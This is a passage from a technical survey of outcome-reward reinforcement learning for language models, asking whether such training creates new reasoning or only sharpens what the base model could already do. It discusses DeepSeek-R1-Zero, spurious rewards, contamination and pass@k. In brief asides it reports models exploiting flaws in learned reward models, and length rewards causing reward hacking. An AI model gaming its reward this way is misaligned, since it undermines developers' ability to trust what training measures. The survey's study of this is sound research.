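$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

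The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as $q$ favours outputs that are rare under $\pi_0$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of departing. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

$$-\beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator does not sum to 1 over all outputs, so divide it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, to get a proper policy:

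$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second is largest when $q = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the starting policy reweighted by exp(reward/$\beta$). Control theorists had this result by 2007, and researchers training language models largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

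Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what it implies when the reward is 0 or 1. If the starting policy succeeds with probability $p$, the best policy succeeds with probability

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

In other words, the odds of success rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.1$ this factor is about 22,000:

- a success rate of 0.01 becomes about 0.996;
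- a success rate of 0.000001 becomes about 0.02;
- a success rate of zero stays zero.

The reweighting also treats all correct solutions alike. If the starting model writes nine correct algebraic proofs for every correct geometric one, the best policy, $\pi^*$, keeps that ratio. It produces only correct solutions that the starting model could already produce, along with a smaller share of its mistakes. This is the formal basis for the view that outcome training only sharpens the starting model, and *The Invisible Leash* (2025) proves a version of it for a fixed question and a fixed starting distribution. A better algorithm or more samples would not remove the limit, since $\pi^*$ is the best that any training method could achieve on this objective.

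### Where the derivation stops short

The derivation finds the best policy for each problem separately, as if learning to solve one problem had no effect on the others. A real model uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose it has an independent 80% chance of getting each step of a certain kind of calculation right. It solves 5-step problems 33% of the time, which gives plenty of reward signal, but 50-step problems only about 14 times in a million. If practice on the short problems raises its accuracy per step to 95%, its success rate on the long problems rises to about 8%, even if no rollout on a long problem earned a reward.

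On the short problems, this training would only have made the model more reliable at what it already did. On the long ones, a tester who allowed a few hundred attempts would probably have found no solution before training and several afterwards, and would have reported new reasoning. So even if rewards only reinforce what the model has already done, training can enable it to solve problems that it couldn't practically solve before.

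Experiments confirm that learning spreads from one set of problems to another, but not that it spreads this far. Shao and colleagues trained a fine-tuned model on English mathematics questions, using a learned reward model to score the rollouts, and its score on a Chinese test rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. He and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions and trained it on generated puzzles, with no dedicated mathematics data. Its score on a test of school mathematics rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, and on the much harder AIME competition from 9.8% to 14.0%. These are success rates for single attempts, so before this training the model may already have been able to solve the same problems, but less reliably.

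The starting policy can also move. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps while training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without fine-tuning on demonstrations. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, replacing the reference once would raise the success rate on the one-in-a-million problem from 0.02 to about 0.998. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that the success rate under repeated GRPO updates converges to a level above the initial one. For a single problem, replacing the reference is still reweighting, but with a weaker penalty. It becomes a more serious objection when combined with shared weights, because each new reference includes what the model has learned from other problems.

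Many recipes, including *AgentMath* (2025) and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), leave out the penalty. Then $\beta$ is zero, and the formula and the theorem no longer apply. Every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, including one that relies on a method the starting model would almost never use. But training still learns only from outputs that the current model samples, so such a method remains hard to learn in practice.

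A language model computes the probabilities of the next token with a *softmax*, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total. The result is always positive if we ignore rounding, so the case in which zero stays zero does not occur. How small a probability the optimum can raise to near certainty depends heavily on $\beta$. Shao and colleagues set it to 0.04, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with 0.001. At 0.001, the odds of success rise by a factor of $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$. A model that picks each token at random from 50,000 writes a given 90-token solution with a probability of about $10^{-423}$, and the formula would turn even this into near certainty.

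*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the algorithms in use only approximate the objective in the derivation. Such numbers are therefore not predictions, but with a penalty this small, the formula rules out almost nothing. The random machine would still fail to learn, because it would never happen to write the solution.

Dymetman shows that real training can also fall short of the formula. If a network cannot represent $\pi^*$, repeating one correct answer may be easier than keeping all of them in proportion. His example uses sequences of three tokens, each with three possible values, and a verifier that accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. Nine sequences pass. The policy, however, chooses the last token based only on the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, training this policy put 97% of the probability on one sequence, although the ideal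 policy would have kept all nine. Dymetman thinks this likely explains, though he gives no formal guarantee, why some trained models solve fewer problems than their starting models when both get many attempts.

### How developers supply the missing successes

In practice, training has to sample a success to learn from it, so most remedies try to make successes more frequent on hard problems. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, keeps only groups that contain both correct and incorrect rollouts (*Reasoning Curriculum*, 2025). This avoids wasted updates but also removes the hardest problems from training.

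A *curriculum* starts with problems that the model sometimes solves and moves to harder ones as it improves. It relies on shared weights to carry progress from the easier problems to the harder ones. Cai and colleagues sample up to 256 solutions to each problem and sort the problems into five grades by how many attempts the first success took. If most of the problems are unsolved, they add easier ones, because training on unsolved problems alone would produce groups of attempts that all receive zero reward. They sort the problems again after each round. Before each round, they also fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, so the gains they report at 256 attempts come from both imitation and outcome training.

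Developers can also make a hard problem easier by placing a hint in the prompt. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), the hint is the first part of a reference solution. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the problems in the paper's hard set within 16 attempts. The success rate usually rises with the length of the hint, so a controller can choose a length that brings the rate close to a target. According to *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, if a hint raises the success rate at all, then after a group of rollouts has failed, more rollouts with the hint are more likely to produce a success than the same number without it. For example, at a success rate of 0.001, eight more unaided attempts have a 0.8% chance of producing at least one success. A hint that raises the rate to 0.1 increases that chance to 57%.

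But a model that succeeds with a hint has solved an easier problem, and it must eventually succeed without hints. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) therefore withdraws the help gradually. At first, half of the prompts include two worked examples, and this share falls steadily to zero by the end of training. One test used Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that is rare in public code. The starting model had read Q code but solved none of the test problems without examples in the prompt, and only 0.4% with them. GRPO alone raised its success rate to 5.0%. GRPO with the gradually withdrawn examples, which had hardly helped the starting model, raised it to 26.3%.

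Training with GRPO alone probably began to work here because the reward gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The zero-signal problem applies in full only to all-or-nothing rewards. But partial credit can also steer training toward the wrong goal. In this case, GRPO alone produced more valid Q code than the version with examples but far fewer correct programs.

The fading examples improved on GRPO in all five puzzle tasks, though sometimes by only one or two percentage points. With a related algorithm, RLOO, they raised the word-sorting score from 20% to 67% but lowered scores on two of the five tasks, including a drop from 8.7% to 1.7% on matrix manipulation. GPT-5.2 wrote the reasoning in the puzzle examples, so any gains should be credited to another model's reasoning as well as to training on outcomes.

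Rewarding individual steps addresses the problem differently, by distinguishing between attempts that all fail. Shao and colleagues also tried a version of GRPO in which a second model scores every step of a solution. They normalize each score by subtracting the mean of all the step scores in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. The advantage of a token is then the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. A failed attempt can therefore be rewarded for a good beginning. But training then depends on the second model, which can misjudge a plausible mistake in a way that a check of the final answer cannot.

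Other methods obtain a signal from failed groups without judging the content. Lin and colleagues give longer failed attempts a small reward to encourage the model to explore, and prefer shorter solutions once it succeeds. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way solved 49.1% of problems from the AMC competition within 64 attempts, compared with 43.7% for GRPO. In its overview, *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that derives advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. These methods can keep a model searching but cannot direct it to the answer, because neither length nor uncertainty indicates which approach is right.

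Developers can also generate new training tasks at whatever difficulty they need. He and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write programs, covering about 100 topics, that generate puzzles at five levels of difficulty and check the answers. They kept 418 programs after discarding those that were faulty, trivial or impossible. The model that writes a program doesn't have to be good at solving its puzzles, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one, as with Sudoku. When they trained a model using these checks, its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose by 14% relative to its starting value, compared with 4% when they trained on answers that a language model had worked out without code. This approach still needs tasks that a program can check, and He and colleagues removed unsuitable topics at the start.

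## The reasoning that appeared in models trained on outcomes

The third thesis, that outcome training produces new reasoning, became plausible to many researchers because of OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 with two graphs of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rises with the computing power used for reinforcement learning in one graph, and with the computing power the finished model uses to think before answering in the other. Both graphs use a logarithmic scale for computing power, so each gain of the same size takes several times more computing power than the last.

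On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74.4% of the problems in a single attempt, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only to 13.4%. Since a majority vote removes scattered errors, as in the chess experiments of Zhang and colleagues, o1's advantage cannot be only that it makes fewer such errors.

The gains were also uneven, which fits the common view that imitation supplies knowledge and reinforcement learning supplies reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 raised the physics score from 59.5% to 92.8% but the biology score only from 61.6% to 69.2%. Biology questions probably depend more on knowing facts. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the score rose only from 88.0% to 90.8%, although it had little room to rise.

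OpenAI wrote that o1 had learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one failed. Outsiders could not easily check this because OpenAI hid the raw reasoning traces from users. The announcement also does not identify GPT-4o as o1's starting model, so the scores compare two products rather than one model before and after a single stage of training.

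### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek made that comparison possible by applying GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper. They prompted the model to reason before answering, but did not tell it how to reason.

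The reward had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. The accuracy part checked the final answer to a mathematics problem against the known one, and ran the model's code for a programming problem on test cases. The format part checked that the model had put its reasoning between prescribed tags. The developers did not use a second network to judge the reasoning, because they had found that a model tends to exploit such a network's flaws during large-scale training. Nothing in the reward favoured long traces, checking or backtracking.

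At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote among several answers raised the final score to 86.7%. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, accuracy on the hardest of the five grades of competition problems in MATH rose from about 55% to 90%.

Part of the rise on AIME probably came from learning to answer questions at all, since a base model has only been trained to continue text. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model with ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored 39.2%. That score is an imperfect baseline too, but it suggests that the initial score of 15.6% understates what the base model could do. R1-Zero still scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek-V3.

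R1-Zero's traces grew steadily during training, eventually to thousands of tokens. Guo and colleagues attribute this growth to the model's own adaptation, and the reward was not based on length. But the developers set the length limit, and when they doubled it from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both response length and accuracy jumped.

The traces also contained more signs of checking. Three experts listed reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and the model used these words five to seven times as often by the end of training as at the start. The list also includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* takes this as evidence that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. However,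 the spike came around the time the length limit changed, which may have contributed to it.

The best-known example comes from an intermediate version of the model. It was solving an equation with nested square roots and had squared both sides twice when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and squared both sides again. The published excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer, so we can't tell from it whether going back helped.

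### What the base model could already do

R1-Zero learned without demonstrations only in the sense that DeepSeek did not fine-tune it on them before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* states that the base model saw a significant volume of reasoning traces, and that this exposure lets the model generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones and improve them. This is close to a description of sharpening, although the same developers also wrote that reasoning strategies emerged from reward alone.

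*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's prompt, and found that the base model already produced a fair amount of self-reflection, including the words "Aha" and "wait". On the same questions, R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate. Outcome training therefore made this behaviour more common but did not create it. The accuracy result is harder to interpret, because a model may reflect more on problems it finds difficult. Reflective responses could then be less accurate on average even if reflection helped on every problem.

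Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) reported a similar finding in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*. They trained base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on outcomes, and concluded that the base models could already perform individual actions such as checking a result, and that outcome training taught them to combine these actions into one deliberate process. They also tried rewarding length directly, but this could lead to reward hacking, with longer responses and no better reasoning. They therefore regard length as a consequence of better reasoning, not its cause.

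Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies that look for patterns of internal activity corresponding to particular behaviours. One such study suggests that base models already contain a pattern associated with backtracking. According to another, base models have the basic reasoning abilities, and later training teaches them when to use those abilities. The survey also covers work that maps reasoning traces as trees. In that work, reasoning models did better than base models mainly because they explored more varied solution paths, rather than because each step was more accurate. This matters for the argument about compounding errors, since a model that can abandon a bad path does not need every step to be right.

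Hu and colleagues also report a finding by Gandhi and colleagues, who compared Qwen models with Meta's Llama models and primed the weaker family with reasoning behaviours. They identified four helpful habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Base models that already had these habits improved with outcome training, while those without them struggled to benefit from it. The effect of the reward therefore depended on what the model had already learned by imitation. Priming a model with examples of good habits is also imitation, so the reward alone should not be credited with any improvement that priming makes possible.

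This evidence doesn't show whether the reasoning was new. Someone who can multiply single digits, carry and add may still be unable to multiply two long numbers until they learn the order of the steps, and learning it is a real gain. But under the definition used here, a model that learns to combine steps in this way has gained new reasoning only if the base model would practically never have combined them by chance.

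### Rewards unrelated to correctness

If a model learns to reason from information about which attempts succeeded, removing that information should stop it from learning. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with several kinds of reward. The table shows the gains reported in the paper's first version on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

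| What the training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer to a single training problem | 26.0 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. They even did better than rewards for using the required format, which taught the model something the test needed, so it is hard to explain the gains by the content of the reward. Training on a single problem gave nearly all of the gain from correct rewards, although one problem can hardly teach the methods needed for the other 500. In both cases, training seems to have changed the model's general way of answering.

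*Spurious Rewards* traces the effect of random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of rollouts can move a token's probability. Without clipping, the updates should cancel out on average when a coin toss decides each reward, because every rollout is equally likely to have a positive or a negative advantage. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08. Since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping can limit decreases but never increases, and the token tends to become more probable. A token with a probability of 0.01 can move only between 0.008 and 0.012, so clipping can limit changes in both directions. Training on random rewards can therefore reinforce whatever the model already tends to do.

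Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often wrote solutions in the style of a Python program without running any code. It did this in 65% of its responses before training and in more than 90% after training with spurious rewards. These solutions were correct more often than its others, so its score rose. The same rewards often produced no gain in the Llama 3 and OLMo2 model families. The plain-language summary of *Spurious Rewards* concludes that such training can improve scores without teaching new reasoning skills. It recommends testing new methods on several model families and always including a run with spurious rewards for comparison.

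*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers, reports that a different prompt alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 performance by 19.4% over the default prompt. If changing the prompt helps nearly as much as training on random rewards, the score before training was a poor measure of what the model could do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the papers' scores with official or standardised results for the same models, and argued that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training.

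These results do not apply directly to R1-Zero, which started from a different and much larger model. They also do not show that the reward's content is irrelevant, even for Qwen, since correct rewards added 7.7 points more than random ones. Chen, Min and colleagues had already excluded their Qwen2.5-Math-7B results from their study because they thought the model's specialisation might distort conclusions about reinforcement learning.

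### Test problems in the training data

Another possible explanation is *contamination*, meaning that test problems, or close copies of them, were in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training text. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that when given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8%. This shows that Qwen had memorised many of the questions, though it does not directly show that it had memorised the answers. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which took place after the Qwen2.5 models were released. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and test problems in MATH are very similar.

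*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that spurious rewards shift the model from general reasoning to retrieving answers that it had stored but did not reliably use. This would explain how the model could have stored the answers without scoring high at first, and why random rewards raised its score. Contamination is compatible with the reinforcement of existing habits, since retrieving a stored answer can be one of those habits.

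*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the contamination account on RandomCalculation, a newly generated set of arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. When the researchers rewarded correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and could exceed the best of 16 attempts before training. With random or incorrect rewards, it stayed at its original level or made small, unstable gains, which they attribute to the model learning the required format. This is good evidence that correct rewards teach the model something on problems it cannot have memorised. But arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways, and the Python-like style that helped on MATH-500 may not have helped here.

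Contamination could also explain R1-Zero's gains. DeepSeek removed any training text that shared a sequence of ten tokens or words with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases, so tests released before 2024 may be contaminated. AIME 2024 could be too, because it took place early that year and the base model's training text runs to July 2024. The 2024 Chinese national mathematics olympiad is a better test because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, it came after that cutoff. R1-Zero solved 88.1% of its problems, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain most of R1-Zero's gains, even if it explains Qwen's.

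### Later results with random rewards

By late 2026, researchers had found gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family and on uncontaminated problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation*, which reports gains in other families, disputes the explanation based on clipping. It argues that clipping makes the model's outputs more predictable, but that the bias is too small to teach the model anything and greater predictability alone does not improve accuracy. It proposes that the strength of the starting model matters, because random rewards do harm when they reinforce wrong attempts, and a model that is usually right makes few of them.

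In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on OLMo-2, whose developers have published copies of the model saved at many points during training. They used synthetic arithmetic problems, so the model could not have memorised the test. The first of their two main copies was saved at the end of general text prediction, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and solved 2.5% of the problems. The second was saved after a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen and task-focused text, and solved 13.5%.

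Mao and colleagues then trained both copies on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, so any difference had to come from the copies themselves. On the earlier copy's rollouts, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs and the later copy gained 4.5. On the later copy's rollouts, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Both copies had the same number of wrong attempts rewarded by chance, so that number cannot explain why the later copy improved more.

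The best runs gained far more than the average. In one run, the later copy reached 80% after training on the earlier copy's rollouts. But that run accounts for almost all of the average gain of 4.5 points, and the other fifteen runs gained less than half a point on average. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards contain no information about correct answers, but picking the best of 16 runs by test score uses such information. The averages therefore better reflect what random rewards do by themselves.

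Another experiment replaced the training problems with random tokens. It started from a copy of the model that had been trained on 50 billion tokens of the more carefully chosen text and solved 20.5% of the real test problems. When the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning was kept, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The model could not have learned from solving problems, because the training contained none. Instead, the instruction seems to have prompted it to behave as it would on a mathematics problem, and some runs happened to reinforce useful parts of that behaviour.

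Across many copies of OLMo-2, Mao and colleagues found three stages. Early in text-prediction training, even correct rewards hardly helped. Later, correct rewards helped but random ones did not. After the developers added the more carefully chosen text, random rewards also produced large gains in some runs. Two copies that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Imitation had therefore given the second copy something that its starting score did not reflect, and outcome training brought it out. These results support the view that outcome training depends on what the model learned earlier, but they do not show that a model trained with correct rewards learns nothing more.

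*Checking the Checkers* still treats the cause of these gains as an open question, because the studies use different prompts, clipping and models. According to the paper, the studies agree that a model's existing tendencies can matter more than the reward, and that almost any reward can look useful if the test was released before the model.

Correct rewards nevertheless raise single-attempt accuracy greatly, including on problems that a model is unlikely to have seen. Even when the model has seen none of the test problems, the size of the rise does not show whether the reasoning is new. R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6% on AIME 2024 is an average over 30 problems. The base model might have solved each problem in 15.6% of its attempts. If so, 16 independent attempts would have solved any given problem with a probability of about 93%, and training mostly made the model more reliable. Or it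 might have solved about five problems every time and the other 25 never, in which case most of the solutions that R1-Zero found were new. Both cases give the same scores before and after training, and only repeated attempts by the base model can distinguish them.

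## Whether trained models solve problems their base models cannot

Researchers distinguish these two cases by letting both models attempt each problem many times and comparing their pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The results suggest sharpening if the base model catches up as $k$ grows, and new reasoning if the trained model solves problems that the base model never does.

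### Estimating success over many attempts

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to make $k$ attempts at each problem and record whether any of them succeeded, but the result varies a lot from one run to the next. The standard method, which comes from research on code generation, makes $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the $c$ correct ones. The estimate is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

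The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. Suppose 2 of 256 attempts are correct. For $k = 128$, the estimate is

$$1-\frac{128 \times 127}{256 \times 255} \approx 0.75.$$

This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true pass@k. Putting the observed success rate of 2/256 into $1-(1-p)^k$ would give 0.63 instead, but this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

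If $k$ equals $n$, the estimate for each problem is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. The right-hand end of a pass@k curve, where the base model is most likely to be ahead, is therefore the least reliable point unless the researchers made many more attempts than $k$.

To see how the curves can cross, suppose a base model succeeds in 2% of its attempts at each of two problems. After training, the model succeeds in 90% of its attempts at one problem and never solves the other. The average scores are:

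| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

In this example, training made one solution much more likely, but the model lost another and gained no new ones. A crossing alone does not prove that a model gained nothing new, because it could lose ten solutions during training, gain five that its base model would never have found, and still end up with the lower curve. Researchers therefore need to check which problems each model solves, as well as how many.

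### Where the curves cross

The best-known study of this kind, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures before and after outcome training. It was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For mathematics, the base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained versions came from an open project that had used GRPO and rewarded only correct answers. The six test sets ranged from school mathematics to AIME 2024. The largest $k$ was 128 for most of the larger sets and 1,024 for the small competition sets.

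The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every test set, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Two other trained models known for high AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30% ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but also eventually fell behind.

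The pattern was the same on programming and visual problems. The starting models in those tests had already learned from demonstrations, including DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces in one case, so the tests show what outcome training adds to imitation in general.

Yue and colleagues also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as they trained it with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

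| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. By then the model was mostly learning the specific training problems, which may explain part of the loss at 256 attempts.

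Yue and colleagues' claim that training narrows what a model can solve is weaker than their claim that training does not widen it. When they compared six training algorithms, all six trained models did slightly better than the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts, scoring between 96.4% and 97.4% against 96.2%. The model trained with Reinforce++ was slightly ahead on all three sets of problems. These differences amount to only a few problems, so it is safer to say that the trained and base models were about level.

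The lists of solved problems are better evidence that training did not add new reasoning. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which Qwen2.5-7B had also solved. In a group of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average next-token penalty, which is low for text to which a model assigns high probability. For two AIME problems, they sampled 16 responses from each model. The base model's perplexities for the trained model's responses were at the low end of the range for its own responses.

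This shows that the trained model's responses are typical of the base model overall, but it is weak evidence about individual steps. In a response of 1,000 tokens, replacing a token that has a probability of nearly 1 under the base model with a one-in-a-million token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. Perplexity could therefore easily miss a decisive step that the base model would almost never take.

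The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, continued to solve clearly more problems than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the number of attempts per problem grew. Oat-Zero-7B, which started from the same base model and was trained on outcomes, did not. Imitation can therefore add solutions that the student would rarely or never have found. But the distilled model's teacher was much larger and had itself been trained on outcomes, so the comparison does not show that imitating human text would also add such solutions.

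Yue and colleagues suggest why outcome training found new strategies in Go but apparently not in language models. A language model has far more possible outputs than a Go player has moves, so it can make reasonable attempts only after learning to predict text. But most attempts that depart from what it learned are nonsense and earn no reward, so outcome training keeps the model close to where it started.

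### Lucky guesses

Given enough attempts, a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Guessing can also favour the base model, because its answers vary more. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses to each of 120 AIME problems from a small Qwen3 model. The base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers per problem, compared with 8.0 for its trained version.

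Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore count an attempt as a success only if its reasoning trace is also correct. Cai and colleagues cite this work as evidence that outcome training encourages correct reasoning.

To check whether correct answers came from correct reasoning, Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one correct trace for 24 of its 25 hard problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems whose answers the model might have guessed. The base model had a correct trace for 5 of the 6 remaining hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

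These numbers are small, and one of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two arithmetic errors. The problem is to find how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The solution sets up the right equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, giving the correct answer, 73. The method is sound, but a strict reader would reject the solution.

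The programming results are harder to explain by luck, because a program must pass every test. Guessing therefore probably explains some of the base models' success on AIME at 1,024 attempts, but not the general pattern.

### Longer training and longer solutions

Another objection is that the trained models in these comparisons had not been trained for long enough, or on enough kinds of problem. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for longer in *ProRL* and reported that outcome training can produce solutions absent from the base model, including on tasks where the base model failed however many attempts it made.

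Such a test cannot establish a claim about "however many" attempts, because the curves in *ProRL* stop at 256. Cai and colleagues calculate that if 256 independent attempts at a problem all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. But the rate is unlikely to be that high for many problems at once, and a model that goes from no successes in 256 attempts to frequent success has gained something important.

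A trained model that solves a problem its base model never solves in testing need not have learned any new step. It may only have become more reliable at steps the base model already took fairly often, just as practice on short calculations can make long ones solvable. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the solution on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts, too rarely for any test to detect. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the solution in $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of its attempts.

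The trained model in this example has new reasoning by the definition used here, because the base model could not produce the whole solution in any practical number of attempts. Someone who focuses on the individual steps would say that training only made the model more reliable at steps it already knew. Both descriptions are accurate, so researchers who appear to disagree about *ProRL* may agree about what the training did.

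One way to examine the steps separately is to substitute the trained model's tokens at some positions while generating text with the base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. At each position, they compared the two models' most probable tokens. If these differed, they used the trained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model.

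The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but single-attempt accuracy on the 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. So the base model can write nearly all of a good solution if something else chooses a small share of the tokens. We would expect this from the 20-step example, provided that the borrowed tokens improve steps that the base model sometimes takes anyway.

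In a sample of successful responses to hard problems, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording rather than obvious decisions about how to reason. These tokens also affected what came after them, because the base model continues from the text so far. The average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, almost as long as the trained model's.

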